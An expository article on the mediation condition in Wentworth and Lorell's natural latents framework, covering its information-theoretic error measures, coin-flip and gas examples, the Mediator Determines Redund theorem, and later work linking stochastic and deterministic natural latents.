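# The mediation condition in the natural latents framework

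## What the mediation condition says and how its error is measured

The natural latents framework is a set of definitions and theorems in probability theory about when two agents that predict the world alike must share concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who publish on the online forum LessWrong, set out its two conditions in *Natural Latents: The Math* in December 2023. Mediation is one of them. A concept mediates between several parts of the world when those parts are independent, or nearly so, for anyone who knows the concept's value. For instance, the rolls of a loaded die are independent for someone who knows exactly how the die is loaded.

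Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions yet have nothing in common internally, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a May 2024 post, gives an example. Alice models a long list of numbers as rolls of a single biased die, while Bob models the same list with a large neural network. Whenever they try to bet against each other, their odds match. Alice wants to know whether anything inside Bob's network corresponds to the bias of her die. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask the same question about humans and AI systems, people from different cultures, and a scientific theory and its successor. Their work grew out of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds in the same world will converge on largely the same high-level concepts.

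### Observables, latents and shared information

The observables, X1 to Xn, are the variables that an agent can measure. In the example, X1 might be the first hundred numbers and X2 the next hundred. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible value of the observables and can agree on a way to divide them into parts. They do not assume that the agents agree about anything else.

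A latent Λ is a variable that an agent adds to its model of the observables X. The framework defines a latent entirely by the distribution P[Λ|X], which gives the probability of each value of Λ for each possible value of X. This distribution is enough because both agents already agree on P[X], so each has only P[Λ|X] left to choose. For the die, P[Λ|X] gives the probability a reasonable observer would assign to each possible bias after seeing a record of rolls. For the average energy of a gas, it puts all the probability on one value, because the state of the gas fixes its energy.

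Two variables are conditionally independent given Λ if someone who knows Λ learns nothing about one of them from the other. The mutual information I(X1;X2) measures how far two variables are from being independent. It is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The entropy H(X) of a variable is the average uncertainty about it in bits; a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives an example with two variables that each have ten equally likely values and always fall in the same half of their range. Learning one cuts the possibilities for the other from ten to five, so their mutual information is log2 10 − log2 5 = 1 bit.

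Conditional mutual information, I(X1;X2|Λ), is the mutual information between X1 and X2 computed separately for each value of Λ and then averaged. If Λ records which half of the range the two variables fall in, the conditional mutual information is zero, because given the half, each variable is equally likely to take any of five values, and knowing one does not help predict the other.

The last tool is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions, D_KL(P || Q). It is the average of log2(P/Q), weighted by the probabilities in P, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. *Computation of Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Bayesian Networks* notes that researchers who fit network models to data use it as their basic measure of the distance between the fitted distribution and the true one.

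### Exact mediation

A latent mediates exactly between the observables when

P[X|Λ] = ∏j P[Xj|Λ]

for every value of X and Λ. Given the latent, the probability of a whole set of observations is just the product of the probabilities of its parts. Wentworth and Lorell ask this of both agents' latents, on the ground that anyone who builds a model of how data arise normally wants it to explain all the interactions between the data. Their picture for the two-variable case is a pipe between X1 and X2: whatever the two have in common has to pass through Λ.

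The corresponding diagram is a small Bayesian network, with an arrow from Λ to each Xj and no arrows among the Xj. It is shorthand for the equation P[X,Λ] = P[Λ] ∏j P[Xj|Λ]. Only the missing arrows constrain the distribution. An arrow allows a dependence but does not require one, so a distribution in which X1, X2 and Λ are mutually independent also satisfies the diagram.

The standard example is repeated rolls of a die with unknown bias. If an observer who does not know the bias sees a run of sixes, she should raise her estimate of the probability that the next roll is a six, so the rolls are not independent for her. Once she knows the probability of each face, she learns nothing more about the next roll from the earlier ones, and the mediation condition holds exactly.

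The physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X1 and X2 be the molecule-level states of two chunks of gas that are some distance apart. Measuring one chunk gives a good estimate of the other's temperature. Given the temperature, the two states are very nearly independent, because the chaotic motion of the molecules destroys almost every other connection between them. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) uses well-separated chunks because neighbouring chunks interact directly. If the gas is in a piston that can exchange heat and matter with its surroundings, the latent has to include pressure as well as temperature.

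Wentworth and Lorell define the mediation condition relative to an agent's model, so the chunks have to be independent, given the latent, in the agent's own probabilities. An agent that cannot trace the history of each molecule can therefore have temperature as its mediator. One reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* doubted that the chunks are independent even approximately. If the container began with a warm side and a cold side, then because physics is deterministic, the gas can have reached only a small fraction of the detailed states that fit its final temperature, and a computer without limits could find further correlations between the chunks. The objection is right about the physics, but the definition still holds, because the unlimited computer would need a richer latent.

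### The difference from causal mediation

Statisticians already use the word "mediation" in a different sense. In causal mediation analysis, a treatment affects an outcome partly through an intermediate variable, as when exercise lowers blood pressure partly by reducing weight. The analysis splits the total effect into a natural indirect effect, which runs through the intermediate variable, and a natural direct effect, which does not. The word "natural" appears in both fields by coincidence. *LaMe* (2026) presents a method for estimating the two effects in systems with many variables. In a simulation with ten latent dimensions, its estimates were accurate when the fitted model had at least ten dimensions and inaccurate when it had fewer. A large direct effect is a legitimate finding in causal mediation analysis, whereas the natural latents framework has no effects to estimate and counts any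 dependence that remains between the observables as error.

The arrows in Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams do not stand for causes. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* explains this with an assembly line on which a fault at one step can lead to faults at the next. The obvious diagram is a chain that starts at step one, but one can also draw a chain that starts at step three and runs in both directions. The second diagram incorrectly represents what would happen if an engineer intervened at some step, but the two are equivalent as descriptions of how probable each combination of faults is, and their KL errors are equal.

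For two observables, this means that X1 ← Λ → X2 and X1 → Λ → X2 express the same condition. A mediator can therefore be a common cause, like the bias of a die, or a message. In an example from *The Concepts*, one person draws green and purple lines, copies only the green ones and sends the copy to a second person, who adds purple lines of his own. The green lines mediate between the two pictures. In X1 → Λ ← X2, the latent depends jointly on both observables. This arrangement is not equivalent to the others, and mediation tends to fail there.

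### Approximate mediation

Exact independence is rare outside textbook examples, so the framework allows an error ε. A latent mediates to within ε when

D_KL(P[X,Λ] || P[Λ] ∏j P[Xj|Λ]) ≤ ε.

The first distribution is the real one. The second is what the diagram would give if it held exactly, with the same latent and the same relation between the latent and each separate observable. For two observables the divergence reduces to a familiar quantity. Writing P[x1,x2,λ] as P[λ] P[x1,x2|λ] and cancelling P[λ] inside the logarithm gives

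D_KL = Σ P[λ] P[x1,x2|λ] log2( P[x1,x2|λ] / (P[x1|λ] P[x2|λ]) ) = I(X1;X2|Λ),

where the sum runs over all values of x1, x2 and λ. The mediation error is thus the number of bits that the observables still share once one knows the latent. Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, work with the condition in this form. With more than two observables the same cancellation gives the sum of the separate entropies H(Xj|Λ) minus the joint entropy H(X|Λ).

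No fixed number of bits counts as a small error. *A Visual Guide* works through a latent with an error of 0.9 bits and notes that whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose. A sensible benchmark is I(X1;X2), the information that the observables share without conditioning on a latent.

### Two flips of a coin

A simple example is two flips of a coin whose bias θ, the probability of heads, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging θ² over all biases gives a probability of 1/3 for two heads. Two tails also have a probability of 1/3, and the two mixed results have a probability of 1/6 each. Each flip on its own has a 1/2 chance of heads, but if the first flip is heads, the chance that the second is also heads is 2/3.

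If the latent is the coin's bias, the mediation error is zero, which one can check from P[Λ|X]. After two heads, the probability density for the bias θ is 3θ². Multiplying this by 1/3, the probability of two heads, gives θ², which is the probability that two independent flips of a coin with bias θ both land heads. The same check works for the other outcomes.

A constant latent has the same value whatever happens, so it gives no information about the flips, and the error is all the information that the flips share. The second flip has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to h(1/3) once the first flip is known, where h(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. The error is therefore 1 − h(1/3), or about 0.082 bits.

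The number of heads is a worse candidate than a constant, even though it is the usual summary of what the flips reveal about the bias. If the count is zero or two, both flips are determined, so they share no information. If the count is one, which happens a third of the time, either flip determines the other, so they share a full bit. The error is therefore 1/3 of a bit, four times that of the constant. Because the count depends on both flips, learning it creates a connection between them that the coin itself does not.

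Wentworth and Lorell give a similar warning in *The Math*. If a die is rolled many times, its bias is an approximate natural latent, but the exact frequencies of the six faces in those rolls are not, even though the two are numerically very close. Someone who knows the exact frequencies and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll by counting.

More data does not fix this. Two batches of 1,000 flips of the coin above have about 3.9 bits of mutual information. Conditioning on the exact total number of heads raises this to about 5.1 bits because, given the total, the count in one batch determines the count in the other.

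The problem comes from the last digits of the frequencies, which record the details of this particular set of rolls. Wentworth and Lorell fix this by drawing a value at random from the probabilities that the rolls give to each possible bias. This value has exactly the same statistical relation to the rolls as the true bias does, so its mediation error is also zero. In a comment on the post, Wentworth calls the small amount of noise from the draw essential because it wipes out those last digits. Too little precision also causes error. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post from July 2024, takes the bias only "to reasonable precision". Given the rounded bias, two batches of rolls are only approximately independent, because each still carries a little information about the digits that the rounding removed.

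### Why mediation alone is not enough

Finding a mediator is easy. A copy of X1 always mediates between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known, X2 can't reduce uncertainty about it any further, so I(X1;X2|X1) = 0. In the gas, the complete molecular state of one chunk mediates exactly between the two chunks, while the temperature does so only approximately. A latent with a different value for every possible pair of observations also has zero error. With more than two observables, a copy of all but one of them is a mediator.

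A mediator also remains a mediator when one adds unrelated noise to it. In an example from *The Math*, the bias of a coin together with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future date makes the flips exactly as independent as the bias alone. Adding related information can introduce error. In the two-flip case, the bias together with the number of heads has an error of 1/3 of a bit, the same as the number of heads alone.

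At the other extreme, a constant is an exact mediator only when the observables are already independent. In the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours, regions far apart are nearly independent when the alignment is weak, so there is almost no dependence for a latent to explain.

Alice can use the bias of the die as her latent while Bob uses a complete transcript of the first batch of rolls. Both latents mediate between the batches, and the two agents make the same predictions, but Bob's latent contains details of individual rolls that Alice cannot recover from hers. Mediation requires a latent to include what the observables share but does not limit what else it may contain. The second condition, redundancy, sets that limit by requiring that any single observable be enough to determine the latent.

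## Mediation combined with redundancy

A latent Λ' that satisfies the redundancy condition is a "redund". In the exact case there is a function fj for each observable with Λ' = fj(Xj), and all these functions return the same value. For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell use the conditional entropy H(Λ'|Xj), the average uncertainty about Λ', in bits, that remains for someone who knows Xj. A latent is a redund to within ε when

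H(Λ'|Xj) ≤ ε for every j.

A natural latent is a latent that is both a mediator and a redund. In the paper's example of redundancy, the observables are small patches of a picture of a bike and the latent is the bike's colour. The colour is a redund insofar as each patch on its own reveals it. The condition applies to every observable, so a patch that shows only the road would break it.

This condition rules out Bob's transcript of the first batch of die rolls. If the die is nearly fair and the first batch has 100 rolls, someone who has seen only the second batch is still missing more than 250 bits of the transcript. The die's bias, stated to reasonable precision, satisfies the condition if the batches are long enough to estimate it.

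If H(Λ'|Xj) is small, then some function of Xj equals Λ' with high probability, though *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves this question open. By a standard inequality, the best guess of Λ' from Xj is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits.

### Earlier forms of redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's first version of the condition was weaker in two ways. In 2023 they called it "insensitivity" and asked only that an observer lose almost no information about the latent when any one observable is missing. In symbols,

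I(Λ';Xj|all the other observables) ≤ ε for every j.

Weak redundancy requires that the latent can be estimated nearly as well after any one observable is dropped. The bias of a die rolled 1,000 times approximately satisfies this, because 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as 1,000. Strong redundancy requires any single observable to give nearly as much information about the latent as all of them together. The die does not satisfy this, because one roll gives far less information about the bias than 1,000 rolls. With only two observables, the weak and strong forms are the same.

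The usual way to get from weak to strong redundancy is to group the observables, for instance into the first 500 rolls and the second 500. Grouping also helps with the error bounds, since the bound Wentworth and Lorell proved for weak redundancy grows with the number of observables. The 2025 paper still describes the 999 rolls as an approximate case of redundancy, but this description uses the older condition. The paper's own definition requires grouping the rolls first.

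The other weakness is that the 2023 condition allows noise in the latent. It compares what different observables reveal about the latent, and it can hold even if they leave much of the latent unknown. A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an August 2025 post whose main proof later failed, gives an example. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples at almost exactly the same temperatures. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the mirror from the skin. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, so the temperature satisfies the 2023 condition. But each observation reveals only which side of a threshold the temperature is on.

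A latent that mediates and satisfies the 2023 redundancy condition is a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic natural latent must satisfy the entropy condition, H(Λ|Xj) ≤ ε. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, because I(Λ;X2|X1) can never exceed H(Λ|X1), the uncertainty about the latent that remains once X1 is known. A stochastic natural latent need not be deterministic, since appending an independent fair coin flip to the latent leaves I(Λ;X2|X1) unchanged but raises H(Λ|X1) by one bit.

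The stochastic and deterministic definitions of redundancy can give very different results, as they do for the exact bias of a coin. Two batches of 1,000 flips share 3.9 bits of information. Seeing the second batch after the first doubles the data and narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. The stochastic redundancy error is therefore about 0.5 bits. Larger batches share more information, but the error stays at half a bit. The exact bias fails the deterministic definition completely, because no finite number of flips determines all its digits, so one has to round it.

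### Why the two conditions pull in opposite directions

A mediator has to contain everything that the observables share, even partially. A redund may contain only what each of them has in full. In the exact case with two observables, this puts the two kinds of latent on opposite sides of the mutual information:

H(redund) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ H(mediator).

The first inequality holds because both observables determine the redund, so they share at least as much information as it contains. The second holds because the mediator must account for all the dependence between X1 and X2. A latent that is exactly both a redund and a mediator must therefore have entropy I(X1;X2). In the earlier example of two ten-valued variables, the latent's entropy and the mutual information are both one bit.

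An exact mediator often needs more entropy than any exact redund can have. For example, two flips of a coin with unknown bias share 0.082 bits of information, so an exact mediator needs at least 0.082 bits of entropy. But the only exact redund is a constant, because nothing else can be determined with certainty from each flip alone.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, a LessWrong post, turns this tension into a formula. Let S be I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ), the total information that the latent gives about the two observables taken separately. If the latent is a function of the observables, then

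mediation error = I(X1;X2) + H(Λ) − S,

sum of the redundancy errors = 2H(Λ) − S.

For a fixed entropy H(Λ), raising S lowers both the mediation and redundancy errors, so the two conditions compete only over how much entropy the latent should have. For example, when a coin's bias is rounded, each extra digit lowers the mediation error but is harder to recover from either batch of flips alone. The post treats entropy as smoothly adjustable, but if the observables have finitely many values, it can change only in jumps, because there are only finitely many ways to group those values.

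### Mediator Determines Redund

The central theorem, which Wentworth and Lorell call "Mediator Determines Redund", is that if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ' is a redund over them, then Λ determines Λ'. Neither latent has to satisfy both the mediation and redundancy conditions.

In the framework's picture of Λ as a pipe between X1 and X2, an observer can read Λ' at either end. If the same information is available at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe, so an observer can read it there too. In the gas, anyone who knows the complete molecular state of either chunk can tell whether the temperature is above 50°C, and so can anyone who knows the pressure and temperature.

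The proof with errors takes only a few lines. Write ε_med for the mediation error of Λ and ε_red for the redundancy error of Λ'. The quantity to bound is H(Λ'|Λ), the uncertainty about the redund that remains for someone who knows the mediator. It splits into the part that X1 would remove and the part that X1 would leave:

H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X1).

The second term is at most H(Λ'|X1), because knowing Λ as well as X1 cannot increase the average uncertainty about Λ'. H(Λ'|X1) is at most ε_red by the redundancy condition.

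For the first term, add X2 to Λ'. Extra information on one side can only increase the mutual information, so

I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ',X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2).

Here I(X1;X2|Λ) is the mediation error. The last term is at most H(Λ'|X2), since X1 cannot reveal more about Λ' than is unknown to someone who already has X2. Adding everything up gives

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

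If both conditions hold exactly, the right-hand side is zero and Λ' is a function of Λ. The proof uses only two observables, so the bound does not grow with the number of observables, and one can choose the pair that gives the smallest errors.

The paper derives the same bound by manipulating diagrams, and a later LessWrong post derives it using information theory. The diagram proof uses a rule that Wentworth and Lorell call the Dangly Bit Lemma. If X determines Y to within ε, attaching a copy of Y to X in any diagram raises the diagram's error by at most ε. The proof starts from X1 ← Λ → X2, which has error ε_med, and attaches one copy of Λ' to X1 and another to X2, each adding at most ε_red to the error. Dropping X1 and X2 leaves Λ' ← Λ → Λ', in which Λ mediates between Λ' and itself. That is possible only if Λ determines Λ', and the error of this diagram is exactly H(Λ'|Λ).

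### The theorem applied to 2,000 coin flips

In the paper's numerical example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias Λ mediates exactly between the two batches. The candidate redund Λ' is the median of the first batch, which can be determined only approximately from the second.

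Since the first batch determines its own median, H(Λ'|X1) = 0. Wentworth and Lorell compute H(Λ'|X2) by summing over all pairs of head counts, and get about 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens 6% of the time and leaves up to one bit of uncertainty, for an average of up to about 0.06 bits. The two batches have different medians in about 1.8% of cases.

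The general bound uses the larger redundancy error twice, giving 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate gives 0 + 0 + 0.058, half as much. The true value of H(Λ'|Λ) is lower, at about 0.041 bits, because someone who knows the bias exactly can predict the first median better than someone who has to estimate the bias from the second batch. The median has an entropy of one bit before anyone sees the flips, so even the looser bound implies that knowing the bias removes most of the uncertainty about the median.

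The median is a good redund but a poor mediator. Given the median of the first batch, the batches still share about 2.9 of their original 3.9 bits, because "mostly heads" covers everything from a nearly fair coin to one that always lands heads. The median is therefore not a natural latent, but the theorem still applies to it.

### Smallest mediator and largest redund

A natural latent satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions, so it can serve as either the mediator or the redund in the theorem. When it is the redund, the theorem implies that every other mediator determines it, a property called minimality. If the other mediator has an error of δ, the remaining uncertainty about the natural latent is at most δ + 2ε_red. For example, the history of all the gas between two chunks mediates between them, so the temperature and pressure must be approximately a function of that history.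 Similarly, Alice can recover the rounded bias of her die from Bob's transcript.

Because the natural latent is a mediator, it determines every other redund, a property called maximality. If a redund has an error of δ, the natural latent determines it with an error of at most ε_med + 2δ. In a gas, for example, the temperature and pressure determine anything that one can learn separately from each chunk, such as whether the temperature is above 50°C.

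Two natural latents over the same observables must therefore determine each other. In the exact case, their values correspond one-to-one, though they may have different names, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the approximate case, if both latents have the same errors, each has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of entropy given the other.

Minimality also works as a test for natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a mediator determined by every other mediator must be a natural latent. X1 and X2 are themselves mediators, so each must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. Maximality gives no such test, because in the example of two coin flips, a constant is the largest exact redund but leaves the dependence between the flips unexplained.

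"Smallest" could also mean having the least entropy. A computer can search for a least-entropy mediator more easily than for a latent that every mediator determines. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proves that the two meanings agree to within a small error, provided that some mediator is determined by each of the others. Exact redunds need no such condition. Any two redunds taken together form another redund, so a redund with the greatest possible entropy must determine every other one. Mediators cannot be combined in this way to make a smaller mediator.

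### What stochastic latents lose

All three results weaken if the latents may contain noise. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell instead proved a theorem called "Mediator Bottlenecks Redund". Under this theorem, the redund Λ' gives little or no further information about the observables X once one knows the mediator Λ, so I(Λ';X|Λ) is small. But Λ need not determine Λ' itself, so H(Λ'|Λ) can be large.

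This version also needs a third assumption, that Λ and Λ' are independent given the observables. Suppose that X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips and Λ is a third, private flip. Λ mediates because X1 and X2 have no dependence to explain. Let Λ' record whether the private flip matches X1. The observables contain no information about Λ', so the stochastic redundancy error is zero. But Λ and Λ' together determine X1, so Λ' gives one bit of information about the observables beyond what Λ gives. The independence assumption excludes this case. The deterministic definition excludes it without that assumption, because X1 leaves one bit of uncertainty about Λ', so Λ' is not a redund.

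An agent can always meet the assumption by redrawing her latent at random from P[Λ'|X], as in the earlier fix for the die's frequencies, but the guarantee then applies to the new latent, not the original. If the observables determine the latent, the assumption holds automatically.

Given independence, almost the same proof as above bounds I(Λ';X|Λ) by the same total, ε_med + 2ε_red, with the redundancy errors now measured by mutual information. Minimality then means that every other mediator contains at least the information about X that the natural latent contains. Maximality likewise means that the natural latent contains at least the information about X that any other redundant latent contains.

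Allowing stochastic latents weakens uniqueness most. Two stochastic natural latents contain the same information about the observables, but each may also contain its own noise. If Alice's latent is the bias of a coin together with a private coin flip, and Bob's is the bias together with the roll of a private die, neither can reconstruct the other's latent. A June 2024 addendum by Wentworth and Lorell restores uniqueness for latents that the observables nearly determine, since these can contain almost no noise.

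The deterministic definition includes that requirement. When Wentworth and Lorell published the revised paper in September 2025, they called the earlier version "mediocre" and blamed the stochastic definition, which had added an "ugly and confusing caveat" to every result. They had long used the stochastic definition because it covers more cases, and they did not yet know whether every stochastic natural latent has a deterministic counterpart that is nearly as good.

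## When both conditions can hold, and what approximation costs

Most pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. An exact redund must be a function of each observable separately, so f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. Values of X1 and X2 for which f1 and f2 differ therefore never occur together, and the joint probability table splits into blocks, with zeros everywhere else. Mediation also requires X1 and X2 to be independent within each block. The following table meets both requirements.

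| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The natural latent is the name of the block, which either observable determines. Within the first block, the second row is exactly twice the first, so someone who knows the block learns nothing about X2 from X1. Swapping 0.05 and 0.15 in the third row would leave the block name redundant but break the independence in the second block, giving a mediation error of about 0.075 bits. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the converse also holds, so if two observables are independent given the value of such a constraint, that value is a natural latent.

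A reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* asked why the zeros are necessary. Suppose 0.01 of probability moves from the cell X1 = 2, X2 = 2 to the cell X1 = 2, X2 = 3. Then X1 = 2 can occur with X2 = 3, which can also occur with X1 = 3, so all of these values must carry the same label. The two blocks merge, and the only exact redund left is a constant. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (June 2026) traces this argument to the information theorists Gács and Körner, who showed in 1973 that the largest exact redund is always the label of the connected block, however strongly the variables are correlated within it.

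The old block name is still a good approximate latent after the change. If it is read from X1, about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about it remain given X2, and the mediation error is about 0.006 bits. In a starker example from the same post, X1 is a fair random bit and X2 is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh random bit replaces the copy. These replacements reduce the mutual information only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but they reduce the largest exact redund from 1 bit to zero.

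Approximation does not help with two flips of a coin with unknown bias, because one flip gives too little evidence about the coin. All four outcomes are possible, so there is only one block, and a constant label leaves all 0.082 bits of shared information unexplained. Any other label is far worse. In a two-by-two table of the outcomes, it must vary within at least two of the four rows and columns, and each of these adds ½h(1/3), or 0.459 bits, to the redundancy errors. The total is at least 0.918 bits, eleven times the information the flips share.

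Good approximate latents exist where the blocks are nearly separate. Besides the gas and the long batches of flips, Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current one. Suppose one part of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest is thoroughly scrambled. The conserved part is then approximately a natural latent between the first and last states, because it can be determined from either one and nothing else connects them.

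### How small the errors can be

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (July 2026) works out the smallest possible errors for a pair of Gaussian variables, that is, two measurements that follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. It uses the stochastic errors and starts from an identity that holds for any distribution:

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + mediation error.

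An exact mediator therefore has redundancy error for every bit it carries beyond what the observables share, and it usually has to carry more than they share. For example, a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time share 0.531 bits, but an exact mediator must carry at least 0.873 bits, by a 1975 result of Wyner's. The redundancy errors must then add up to at least the difference, 0.342 bits.

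In the Gaussian case, if the mediation is exact, the larger redundancy error is at least ½ log2(1+ρ). At ρ = 0.3 this is 0.19 bits, nearly three times the 0.07 bits that the variables share, so an exact mediator is a poor choice. As ρ approaches 1, the minimum rises toward half a bit, the same as for two batches of coin flips.

Accepting some mediation error reduces the redundancy errors. If the latent leaves a correlation of r between the variables, the mediation error is −½ log2(1−r²) and the smallest possible redundancy error is ½ log2((1+ρ)/(1+r)) for each variable. At ρ = 0.9 the variables share 1.2 bits, and the best compromise makes all three errors about 0.18 bits. As ρ approaches 1, these errors rise to about 0.21 bits, but the shared information grows without limit, so the latent captures nearly all of it. At exactly ρ = 1 the variables are identical and the errors drop to zero.

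### Many observables

Under weak redundancy, the bound grows with the number of observables because the proof adds them one at a time. It bounds the uncertainty about Λ' that remains given an exact mediator Λ. Each observable added to Λ can reduce that uncertainty by at most ε, the uncertainty about Λ' that remains when one observable is missing, so the bound for n observables is about nε. Grouping 1,000 die rolls into two batches of 500 helps because it reduces the number of observables to two.

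Grouping observables can make the bound much tighter. For example, let Λ' be the side that a coin favours, which is one bit of information. After 999 flips, the average uncertainty about Λ' is roughly 0.041 bits. If each of 1,000 flips is a separate observable, this uncertainty is counted 1,000 times, and the resulting bound of about 41 bits is useless because Λ' contains only one bit. If the flips are instead grouped into two batches of 500, the uncertainty after one batch is higher, at about 0.058 bits, but it is counted only twice, so the bound is about 0.12 bits. Grouping also weakens the mediation condition, because flips within the same batch may then depend on one another given the mediator.

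### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones. A researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Deterministic natural latents have stronger guarantees, especially uniqueness, so it would help if a nearly as good deterministic latent existed whenever a stochastic one did.

If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, so does an exact deterministic one, because the probability table must have the block structure above, and the name of the block is then a deterministic natural latent. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the same implication holds for approximate natural latents. That August they published their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, in which the errors grow by a factor of about nine.

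Wentworth and Lorell first replaced the latent with a fresh draw from P[Λ|X2]. Given X2, this draw is independent of X1, so one of the two redundancy conditions holds exactly. Among latents with this property, they then took one for which reducing any error would raise another, and showed that merging some of its values made it a function of X2.

The factor of nine came from a lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, under which the fresh draw would satisfy the other redundancy condition with at most nine times the original error. The argument began by blanking out the latent most of the time, which scales all its errors down by the same factor. It then replaced the KL divergence with an ordinary squared distance, an approximation that seemed safe once the errors were tiny.

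Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty and were working through the published proof when they found the mistake. The approximation is accurate only when the ratio of the two probabilities it compares is close to 1. Blanking out the latent shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so a ratio far from 1 stays far from 1. Harwood and Gillen found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they strengthened it to show that the error can grow without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests but had attributed them to rounding error.

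The lemma was false, but the conjecture could still be true. In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen reported numerical searches comparing the smallest possible sum of the three deterministic errors with that of the three stochastic errors. The worst ratio they found for observables with two values each was about 1.82. With three values, the search gets stuck more often, and the worst reliable ratios clustered around 1.79. They also came close to a proof for two fair binary observables.

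In those small cases the best deterministic latent was often a constant or a copy of one observable, but these choices do not always work. A reader of their post described two strings of 2k random bits that agree in their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, while a constant and both copies each have an error of k bits.

On August 11, 2026, Lorell announced a proof that he had produced with language models over about a month. He had them write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many values. It states that some deterministic function Γ of the pair satisfies

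I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)]

for every latent Λ, where C is the same number for all distributions. The left side is the sum of the deterministic errors of Γ, and the right side is C times the sum of the stochastic errors of Λ. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771.

A computer check guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended statement. Before Lorell's announcement, another researcher had independently written a formal version of the conjecture without AI. That researcher then used Lorell's files to prove this version too. Lorell's proof is so unwieldy that he declined to write it out in prose, and he would still like one that constructs Γ.

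Contributors soon lowered the constant C to 698 and then to 96. Another Lean proof showed that C must be at least about 1.948, so the earlier searches had missed the worst cases. A further proof, produced mainly with OpenAI's GPT 5.6, covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. It holds for weak redundancy, strong redundancy and the cases between them.

A constant of 96 is still too large for many practical uses. For two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the stochastic errors of the coin's exact bias add up to about one bit. The theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but a constant latent already achieves 3.9 bits. With a constant near 2, the guarantee would be about two bits, which a constant latent doesn't achieve. Lorell also expects a proof with a nearly optimal constant to explain much more about why the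 theorem is true.

### Why the theorem bounds a sum

The theorem limits only the total error, so the new latent Γ may mediate less well than the original latent Λ. One participant in the discussion of Lorell's proof wanted a stronger result, in which Γ would have no more mediation error than Λ and only its redundancy error could grow. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to this that works for any fair bit and a noisy copy of it. Two flips of the coin with unknown bias fit this description, since the second flip differs from the first a third of the time.

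Let Λ reveal the first flip with probability λ and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is (1−λ) × 0.082 bits, slightly less than a constant's. Its only redundancy error is λ × 0.918 bits, because Λ sometimes reveals the first flip, which the second flip alone does not determine. With λ = 0.01, the two errors are about 0.081 and 0.009 bits.

A deterministic Γ with no more mediation error than this cannot be a constant, because a constant's mediation error is the full 0.082 bits. Every non-constant labelling of the four outcomes has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.918 bits, 100 times the redundancy error of Λ. In general the ratio is 1/λ, so it has no upper limit.

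The difference arises because a stochastic latent can behave like a copy some of the time and like a constant the rest of the time, which averages their errors, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other. The bound on the sum still holds because Γ can be the constant, whose total error of 0.082 bits is lower than that of Λ. If Γ were allowed a fixed amount of extra mediation error, the constant would also qualify once λ is small enough, so these examples rule out only the strictest version of the stronger result.

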